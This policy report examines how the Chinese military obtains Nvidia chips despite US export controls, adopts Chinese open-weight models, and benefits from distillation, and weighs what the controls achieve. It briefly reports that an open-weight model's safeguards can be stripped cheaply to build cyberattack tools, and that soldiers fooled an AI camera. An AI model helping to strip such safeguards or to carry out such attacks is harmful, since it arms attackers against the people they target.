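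WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which covers the same study, more cautiously says PLA units sought them. The caution is sensible, since WireScreen found that some tenders failed and suppliers ran short. But WireScreen also examined 20 purchases in detail, and in some of them the units clearly did more than seek chips. In 2023, for example, a cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with security equipment from the American companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising cyberattacks. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a popular program for cracking passwords.

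WireScreen traced 374 companies that supplied these buyers or bid to do so. Some are large, publicly listed firms. Others have a single employee and exist only to bid for one buyer on the Entity List. Some food trading companies became chip distributors on the day they changed their names. Buyers also asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic on paper.

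The American controls have changed this trade but not ended it. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, an earlier study of PLA purchases, identified 97 AI chips that the PLA had bought and concluded that probably none would have needed a licence under the rules at the time. None of the seven vendors it found was on a US list either, and CSET compared listing such vendors one by one to "whack-a-mole". In the newer study, Costello found that military buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing, all of which add cost and delay.

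The largest contract in the WireScreen study is for a cluster of 474 servers. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan (about $55 million). WireScreen's summary does not identify the chips. Each server cost about 835,000 yuan, which at the prices Chinese universities paid in 2026 would buy eight A100s but fewer than two H200s. The cluster could therefore contain nearly 3,800 older Nvidia chips, several hundred newer ones, or something else.

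In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also concluded that China was trying to evade the controls to get chips for military AI. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that Chinese AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail those of Nvidia and AMD. This would explain why PLA units keep asking for American chips despite government support for domestic ones. But the commission's conclusion about evasion, like most of the requests, concerns what China is seeking rather than how much it has received.

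### University purchases and rented chips

In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista found the purchase while reviewing 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 for Reuters. The January 2026 rule did not make such a sale easier, because it excludes buyers on the Entity List. The university bought the chips from a little-known company in the same province, and the record does not show how that company got them.

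The buyer was the university's management school, so the purchase may not have been for a weapons project. Some of the other buyers Baptista found also lack close military ties. The table lists the purchases with a clear price per chip.

| Buyer | Chips | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 256,600 |
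| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 86,000 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 80,800 |

Beihang, like Northwestern Polytechnical, belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities closely linked to the arms industry. C4ADS found purchases on a similar scale by Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defence industry. They bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These orders were part of much larger contracts, which makes them harder to spot.

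Renting is much cheaper than buying. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covers one server, the school rented eight H200s for seven months for about what the management school later paid to buy one. The rental price works out to roughly 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip per hour. The cybersecurity school wanted to adapt and train AI models. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful for designing both airliners and missiles.

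At the time of the H200 rentals, BIS had only just begun to consider H200 sales to China case by case, so the chips had probably entered China without a licence or were in a data centre abroad. If they were abroad, one server would be far too small to trigger the November 2026 rule on remote access, although the Entity List and the rules on military users might apply.

PLA units also rent chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request from a PLA unit for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for computing time to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells access to other firms' machines. At 10 yuan an hour, the price Baptista found in another contract for H800s, that would pay for about 230 chips running continuously for a year. A military customer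 needs only an account to use chips that are already in a Chinese data centre, so, as WireScreen points out, there is no shipment to stop at a border.

### Commercial models on military networks

PLA units can also benefit from American chips without using them. Chinese companies train models on the chips, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, and a unit can then run those models on whatever hardware it has. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that PLA buyers had specified tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of documents from the previous six months.

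Much of the work is ordinary. In August 2025, for example, a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and for help with propaganda and "psychological attack". Recorded Future (2025), a security threat analysis company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry were probably prioritising specialised models they had adapted for intelligence work, because general-purpose models have limits.

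Two House committees added more examples in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating Chinese open-weight models, mostly their use by American companies. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the purchasing records they cite:

- October 2024: models from the Chinese company Zhipu for a military office network
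- January 2026: servers for a command system that would use both Qwen and DeepSeek
- May 2026: models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet connection
- July 2026: DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions

The committees also cite a notice dated 10 July for a cyber training range on which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui province. The notices could describe two stages of one project, or one unit could have copied another's wording, so it would be unwise to count them as separate programmes. Neither the committees nor McFaul and Bresnick link either notice to a real cyber operation that used the model.

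The committees also report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not report what anyone discussed. The visitors could have been commissioning work, giving instructions or just seeing a demonstration.

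The PLA would not need such a channel to get Zhipu's open-weight models, because anyone can download them. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American AI company found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete cyberattack tools without human help, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committee also says a user could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A PLA unit would therefore face few technical obstacles to using the model offensively, whether or not Zhipu approved.

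It is less clear how much of this depends on American chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in a letter about H200 exports that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips. But McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that Zhipu trains on Huawei's chips, so its models may depend much less on American hardware. Even for DeepSeek, stricter controls could affect only future models, since PLA units already have the published ones.

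### From sixteen chips to a radar model

The May 2025 request for sixteen H100s is the clearest example of how a DeepSeek-based system might go from hardware to a military task. The chips were to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in radar and infrared research. A supplier would probably have offered two servers with eight chips each. The chips alone would cost about 4.1 million yuan, or nearly $580,000, at the price Shenzhen University paid for its H100s in 2026.

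The laboratory's engineers could then download both models and copy them to the servers without contacting DeepSeek or Alibaba. Qwen-32B takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100, while DeepSeek-70B needs two. The other thirteen chips could run more copies, adapt the models to the laboratory's own data, or run ordinary physics simulations. Simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does far faster than the H20. This may be one reason the laboratory wanted H100s, although it does not seem to have explained its choice.

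The laboratory was almost certainly asking for American chips to run a model that was also American in origin. The only 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek had improved it by distillation, which here meant training it further on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger model, R1.

It is less clear how the models would help with radar research. Conventional simulation software, rather than a language model, calculates how radar waves scatter off an aircraft. A language model could write and correct that software, extract measurements from technical papers or suggest which shapes to simulate next. Engineers might eventually use the results to make an aircraft harder to detect, or to help a missile recognise one. The request shows that the laboratory wanted the chips and the models for research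 of this kind, but not that the research succeeded or led to a weapon.

### Learning from American models

In distillation, researchers send many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers, and train a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful, because the student can also learn how to reach them. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The team had OpenAI's InstructGPT answer each question eight times, corrected the weaker answers by hand, and used the results for training.

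Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, including over 60 that Cheung had analysed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted a model that could summarise military software, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that it could work entirely inside military networks. Cheung says the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries. (Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force.)

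Some of the 80 papers have little to do with American models. Engineers everywhere use distillation to shrink their own models for small devices. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used it to fit an image-processing model onto a drone, so it could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operator. The Academy of Military Sciences used distillation similarly for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. Both uses are military, but Reuters does not report that either team used an American model as the teacher, and withholding American models might not have affected them.

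Cheung also reads too much into at least one paper, citing work from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide where a model came from. The paper's title and Cheung's own note instead describe an attack on a model that several parties train together, in which distillation helps to hide the tampering. This is a different security problem from secretly copying an American model.

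The evidence against commercial developers is larger in scale, though they dispute it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fudan University, 2026). Moonshot has denied a separate American allegation that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and the Chinese government generally rejects such accusations. Cheung cites a test in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. This suggests distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from chatbot conversations on the public internet.

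If the accusations are correct, a PLA unit that installs a Chinese commercial model gets some of the benefit of American training without contacting an American company. The American company has already paid for the expensive part, which is building the model that produced the answers. Training another model on those answers takes little hardware. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 6 × 32 billion × 16 billion, or about 3 × 10²¹, operations. The laboratory's sixteen H100s could do that in less than six days at 40% efficiency.

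Cheung concludes that distillation plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI. The papers are not enough to determine how important distillation is to the PLA today. They mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024, because publication takes one or two years, and successful military projects may never appear in a journal.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. The company also says the quantities in the purchasing documents are too small to matter. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that, after WireScreen published its study, a company spokesman told the *New York Times* that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than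 the documents show.

Huang has a point about reliance, because an army would be unwise to build a wartime command system around processors that its main rival could stop supplying. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read specify Chinese technology. Taipei Times (2025) reports that a Reuters review of procurement notices and patents found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips, although Reuters could not verify all the tenders. But an army can use a chip without relying on it. A laboratory that lost its supply of H100s during a war could still keep the designs it had made with them. McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American AI hardware, and the buyers who wanted Nvidia processors inside Chinese-brand servers evidently did not consider them too dangerous to use.

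The spokesman is right that no published record describes a cluster close to the size that companies now use to train the best models. That matters only if the PLA wants to train such models itself, and the records suggest it mostly wants to run and adapt other people's. Three H100s can hold both of the laboratory's models, and one rented server can fine-tune a model for a specialist task. The published records also don't show the PLA's total number of chips. They leave out classified purchases, and the 540 records that name a processor can't be used as a chip count, since one may be for a single processor and another for a whole cluster.

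Small orders are also the hardest to stop. BIS might notice 100,000 missing processors, but it is very unlikely to notice sixteen in a country that already has hundreds of thousands of diverted ones. If the controls were meant only to keep chips out of PLA laboratories, Nvidia could reasonably argue that they were bound to fail.

Nvidia's reply does not address the stronger case for the controls, which concerns the companies whose models the PLA adopts. DeepSeek and Alibaba need large numbers of chips, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those companies would slow the PLA too. Their argument depends on PLA units needing the newest models, but in May 2025 the laboratory with the radar project asked for two medium-sized models that anyone could download.

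## Whether the controls slow military AI

A shortage of advanced chips can slow only the military work that needs them. Some of the PLA's AI projects would run on a module small enough for a drone, many would run on one or two servers, and a few would need thousands of processors for months. The Chinese government can also give military buyers priority. As an illustration, if all of China's military AI work needed 30,000 H100s, it would use 1% of the three million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. A shortage would therefore tend to hurt DeepSeek and Alibaba before it hurt the PLA. Most of the effect on the PLA would come later, through the models those companies publish.

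### Drones, missiles and images

A small drone cannot carry an H100 or the battery to power one. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023) compared versions of YOLOv7, a family of object-detection models. The largest version scored about 57% on a standard test of locating and labeling objects in images, but it needed processors too heavy and power-hungry for a small drone. The smallest version is 25 times smaller and does a sixtieth of the calculations, so it could run on a low-power chip, but it scored only 38.7%. Both American and Chinese drones face this trade-off because of limits on weight and battery life.

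Even modest onboard software can be useful. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. It cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes are still imprecise. Forces want this computing on the drone because an enemy can jam or trace a radio link. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives the example of Chornobaivka, where Ukrainian forces quickly found and struck Russian headquarters that had revealed their position.

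Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia gets through grey-market suppliers. A Jetson AGX Orin draws at most 60 watts. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 1,100, well under the lowest US control threshold of 1,600, so the performance limits do not cover it. The rules on military users still apply. Chinese factories can also make chips for this kind of work. They lack the most advanced lithography tools, which may matter more for future drones because newer manufacturing processes get more computing out of each watt.

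In a drone swarm, the aircraft share what they see and divide up the work with little human help. Each needs a small processor and a link that survives jamming. Engineers often train the control software in simulation, which is faster on a large computing cluster but can be done on a small one given more time. The head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, and Steckler found that groups of drones in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot. Ukrainian companies face no American chip embargo, so a lack of chips probably does not explain their slow progress.

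Image analysis on the ground has more power available. The American Maven system relied mainly on computer vision until it recently added language models. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The first, tenfold gain came from an older and cheaper kind of AI, which Chinese engineers can train on Huawei chips or a few servers of old A100s. The later, fivefold gain came from a frontier language model, which is much harder to train without advanced chips. (The official was counting targets processed, and some of them may have been wrong.)

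### Staff work, weapons simulation and cyber operations

A headquarters might use a language model to summarise reports, draft orders or compare plans. PLA units can download Chinese models for this, so the controls delay the PLA only if they delay the companies that make the models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and chips explain only part of that gap. The controls may still have delayed Chinese companies by more than the gap suggests, because without them those companies might have been level or ahead. Even Bresnick, who favours strict controls, thinks it unreasonable to expect them to endanger China's military AI as a whole.

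Weapons simulation is older than modern AI and can run on many kinds of processor. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer. China used its own processors instead and finished the upgrade about two years late. By then another Chinese supercomputer with Chinese chips, Sunway TaihuLight, had become the world's fastest. The ban therefore delayed one machine but did not stop Chinese scientists from running large simulations.

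Laboratories have also found ways around such bans. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons obtained the kinds of Intel and Nvidia chips that anyone could buy on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In July 2025 a PLA buyer requested a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could help model weapons. The H20 is poor at 64-bit arithmetic, so either the job did not need that precision or the buyer settled for what it could get.

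Cyber operations probably depend most on advanced chips. Attackers benefit from using the most capable model available, because a slightly weaker one may miss an important flaw. They also benefit from running many copies at once against different targets. Chinese open-weight models are already good enough to be dangerous, but delaying stronger ones by even a few months can help, since defenders with a better model can use the time to find and repair flaws.

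The table compares these uses. Nobody has measured the delays, so the last column contains rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Use | Computing needed | Substitute for banned chips | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and onboard processing | One low-power chip per weapon | Chinese chips, Jetson modules | Little or none |
| Drone swarms | Small chips on board, a cluster for training | Chinese chips, longer training | Little so far |
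| Image analysis | A few servers | Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips | Little |
| Language models for staff | 8–16 chips to run, thousands to train | Chinese open-weight models | Months |
| Weapons simulation | From one server to a supercomputer | Chinese supercomputers, ordinary processors | Months, or up to two years for a large machine |
| Cyber operations | The newest models, in many copies | Open-weight models, rented chips | Months, and longer for large campaigns |

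### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek's V3 illustrates the wide range in the table's language-model row. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 gigabytes, so it fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H20s.

Suppose a headquarters has 500 officers who each send the model 40 requests a day, and each request and its answer total 2,500 tokens. The headquarters would then use 50 million tokens a day. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the day's work is 2 × 37 billion × 50 million, or 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Eight H20s working at a cautious 10% of their top speed would finish in just under nine hours. A second server to cover busy periods and breakdowns would bring the total to sixteen chips.

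DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, which for 37 billion active parameters comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The headquarters' sixteen H20s would need around 110 years to do that, even at 40% efficiency. DeepSeek's final training run took just under two months on 2,048 H800s, not counting earlier experiments.

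Export controls could not reliably keep sixteen chips from a Chinese headquarters, but they might keep 2,000 from a developer, or at least make them slower and more expensive to get. With half as many chips, DeepSeek would have needed nearly four months for the same run. A two-month delay to an officer's software is unlikely to matter much in a war by itself. It would matter more if the shortage also reduced the number of experiments, because each model builds on what engineers learned from the last.

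The requirements for running models are rising too, even though a large model can now fit on fewer processors. In 2023 Miller and Lohn cited OPT-175B, a Meta model that engineers had to split across sixteen processors. V3 has nearly four times as many parameters but fits on eight, thanks to larger memories and more compact number formats. Requirements are rising because an AI agent that works on a plan for hours uses far more tokens than an officer asking a question. If each of the 500 officers had an agent that used five million tokens a day, the headquarters would need about eighteen servers running day and night. One headquarters could still get them, but if hundreds of units wanted the same, China's shortage of chips would start to limit the PLA directly.

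### Why the effect may take years

Weapons in service today contain chips that engineers chose long ago. In October 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the F-35, an American stealth fighter, had a central processor about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from around 2004. That chip came from a 90-nanometre process, while the new controls targeted factories making processors at 16 nanometres or below.

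Analysts said much the same about the tighter rules of 2023. In the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*, Zhou Chenming, of a military think tank in Beijing, said the PLA's active weapons mostly used 45- and 28-nanometre chips. Andrei Chang, of the magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence*, expected no effect on the PLA's equipment for two or three years. The three years ended in October 2026, and nobody has publicly identified a PLA weapon that was delayed by a lack of advanced chips. Chang's forecast has held up so far, although a secret programme could have been delayed without outsiders noticing.

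In Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst at the Washington think tank, said the December 2024 controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027. US intelligence agencies believe Xi has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by that year. Kavanagh thought the controls were probably aimed mainly at capabilities that would be ready in 2035.

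If she is right, the lack of visible harm to the PLA in 2026 is poor evidence that the controls have failed or that they will work, because a long lag delays any harm but also gives China time to adapt. A weapon due in 2035 may not need its final chips until around 2030, when Chinese factories should be making far more of them. The controls would most hurt projects that need a lot of computing in the next few years and cannot wait.

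Software doesn't have to follow this timetable. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by March a PLA unit was asking for a cyber range that could use DeepSeek's models. So if the controls make Chinese models worse, the PLA should notice within months. Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing, made a similar distinction in 2023 when he said the new rules would affect anything in the military that was "computing intensive", such as training or deploying frontier models.

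### Obstacles that more chips would not remove

The United States has better access to chips than any other country, but its armed forces have been slow to adopt AI. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed procurement rules. The money came from the existing budgets of the armed services, so the programme had to use their contracts and let their committees pick the aircraft.

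Data is another problem. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology official said the service captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. Even models trained on clean data fail in odd ways. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit such weaknesses.

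Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives his own branch as an example of how command culture gets in the way. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, mainly so that the drones could scout for the pilots. Some units found the Shadows so unhelpful that they deployed without them. But officers gained little by reporting failure, and the Army kept the pairing until 2025.

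Most of this evidence is American, and the PLA may have different problems. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has less combat data than American forces and fewer commanders who know what they need. The PLA hopes decision-support software will make up for its weak officer corps, but officers who have learned to wait for orders may be reluctant to act on a machine's advice. But China makes most of the world's commercial drones, which should help it turn a working design into thousands of aircraft.

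Replicator's failure shows that plentiful chips are not enough to field military AI. A chip shortage could still add to the delays in an army that also has poor data and cautious officers, but the failure suggests that many units would have adopted AI late even without the controls.

### The CoCom precedent

The closest historical test is CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls from 1949 to 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw three lessons from it. A short list of controlled goods tends to grow, which makes it harder to enforce. The target finds ways to get the goods. The controls also cause quarrels among allies.

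The Soviet Union worked hard to evade the controls. By the early 1980s, it had assigned about a thousand agents of the KGB, its intelligence service, to steal foreign technology. Some Western companies also sold it willingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Governments also weakened the controls by requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s.

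Estimates of what CoCom achieved are rough. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Mountain had reason to credit his own programme, as the Pentagon did to stress the danger of leaks, and neither estimate separates the effect of the controls from other causes of the lead. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

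Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's own problems held back its technology more than CoCom did. Managers had quotas to meet and risked missing them if they tried a new process. At one chemical plant, they made British suppliers rewrite "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip, the West had usually moved on to newer ones. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, and the study gives solar panels, batteries and telecoms as examples. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade. CoCom's controls leaked, and on this view controls on China should be less effective because its economy is stronger.

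The analogy has weaknesses, some of which favour the current controls. A shipyard can make propellers for years with one smuggled milling machine. A smuggled H100 provides one chip's worth of computing, and a developer needs thousands of them, then newer ones a few years later. Leaks must therefore be large and continuous to defeat the chip controls, though the hundreds of thousands of diverted chips show that they can be. Controls on lithography machines are closer to the CoCom case, but only one company makes the best machines, and that company is much easier to watch than a whole machine-tool industry.

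Lind and Mastanduno also cite DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that controls may speed up Chinese innovation. But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success may owe as much to gaps in the early rules as to Chinese ingenuity. Their comparison with the Soviet Union is more convincing on the limits of a technological lead, since the Soviet Union was behind in electronics throughout the Cold War and was still a dangerous military opponent.

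### Lost revenue and American research

Critics argue that the controls slow the United States too, because American companies that lose Chinese customers have less to spend on research. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the companies whose technology the controls are meant to protect. He also says nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, but the costs he describes are real. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

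Despite the export controls, Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, when China still provided about 13% of its revenue. Demand elsewhere has been so strong that other customers would have bought many of the chips Nvidia could not sell in China. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed to losing Chinese sales. Applied Materials, the largest American one, earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, and its Chinese competitors are gaining customers.

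The export controls could weaken American chipmaking over a decade or more, but they seem unlikely to slow the American military's use of AI soon. The armed forces mostly use models from companies that buy chips, and those companies benefit if fewer chips go to China. Congress also appropriated about $1 trillion for defence in 2026, so a lack of money is not what limits the Pentagon's AI purchases.

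### The race and the Pentagon's plans

American officials often justify faster adoption by describing military AI as a race. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy (Department of War, 2026) names seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One tests ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces, another develops AI agents for battle management, and a third gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models. A new board can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth told officials that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he ordered the department's AI office to measure how fast it deploys the results.

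Perhaps the most important order is that new models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If the controls keep Chinese models a few months behind American ones, the lead helps only a force that can install new models faster than that. An American unit that waits a year for approval might be using an older model than a PLA unit that downloads the latest one from DeepSeek.

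On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires a law from Congress, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the Pentagon memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Each service will have its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). On 1 October a memo ordered the Army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

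Rivalry with China is one reason for this hurry, but the export controls seem to have little to do with it. Hegseth's unclassified strategy refers to "adversaries" but doesn't name China. When he announced the command, he talked about cheap drones defeating expensive weapons, a lesson largely from the war in Ukraine. Steckler thinks that war and competition with China have both made politicians more willing to adopt new technology quickly.

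Ordering the military to move faster also doesn't guarantee that it will. In August 2026, seven months after the strategy, Steckler found that AI was still far from transforming how American forces fight. The best recent example of speed is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American forces used against Iran less than a year after the manufacturer won a $30 million contract. A very small company built it by copying an Iranian design. It was developed quickly because the aircraft was simple and the contract was quick, and America's lead in AI contributed very little.

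### Magnets, motors and weapons production

The Autonomous Warfare Command will need many drones. Chinese companies supply 90% of the US commercial drone market, and American manufacturers depend on China for many parts, including batteries, and for rare earths. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons are not allowed to use Chinese components. Drones also need many simple chips for flight control and communications, and China is on course to dominate the market for these chips.

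Missiles have a similar weakness. The small motors that move a missile's fins use permanent magnets. Manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to some magnets so that they keep working when hot, and use samarium in others that must withstand higher temperatures. In April 2025 China placed all three elements and four others under export licence. Triolo says that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets and that China is unlikely ever to license them for US military use. He expects alternative supplies to take years.

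It is unclear how far this has slowed production, because contractors can draw on stockpiles for months and rarely publish their shortages. It is also unclear how much of the problem the chip controls caused. Triolo blames them for pushing China to build its licensing system, but the April restrictions came straight after Trump's tariffs. The link is stronger for the broader restrictions of October 2025, which followed the Affiliates Rule. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) warned that the October restrictions increased the risks to weapons and chip production.

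The US government wants to end this dependence but cannot yet do without the materials. CNA's *US seeks to limit key materials from China* (2026) reported in July that it was moving to restrict Chinese materials in defence supply chains, and a ban on Chinese critical minerals takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had told contractors it would waive the ban, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state news agency.)

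A US waiver lets contractors use Chinese minerals, but China must still agree to sell the minerals. On 9 November, China extended the pause on its October 2025 export restrictions by only two months (Fitzgerald 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). If the pause lapses in January, China could cut off many of these supplies while the Pentagon is choosing a commander for its drone force.

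## Effects on other Asia-Pacific states

Other Asia-Pacific governments have little say over American or Chinese chip policy, but it affects them in three ways. The United States presses them to copy its export controls. Several make the chips that both powers need or host data centres that use those chips, so a new rule or a war could cost them a large part of their income. Their armed forces also want AI, and most AI chips and models come from American or Chinese companies.

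### Taiwan and the silicon shield

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, most of them in Taiwan. In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that dependence on Taiwanese chips protected the island from China, and he called this protection a "silicon shield". His argument assumes that China depends on these chips, that an attack would stop the supply, and that Chinese leaders care enough about losing it to be deterred.

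China has become less dependent on Taiwanese chips. It provided about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 but only 11% in 2024, largely because the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. In June 2025 Taiwan added its own restrictions, requiring its exporters to get permission to supply Huawei and SMIC. Chinese companies still buy phone processors and many older chips from Taiwan.

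The second premise is much stronger. TSMC's factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant contact with foreign suppliers, so an invading army could capture them and still produce very few chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can test the third premise directly, and there is little historical evidence for it. China threatened Taiwan in the crises of the 1950s but did not invade, even though the island had no chip industry to protect it. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce China's economic output by nearly 17% in the first year. Much of that loss would come from sanctions and lost trade, whether or not China still bought processors from TSMC.

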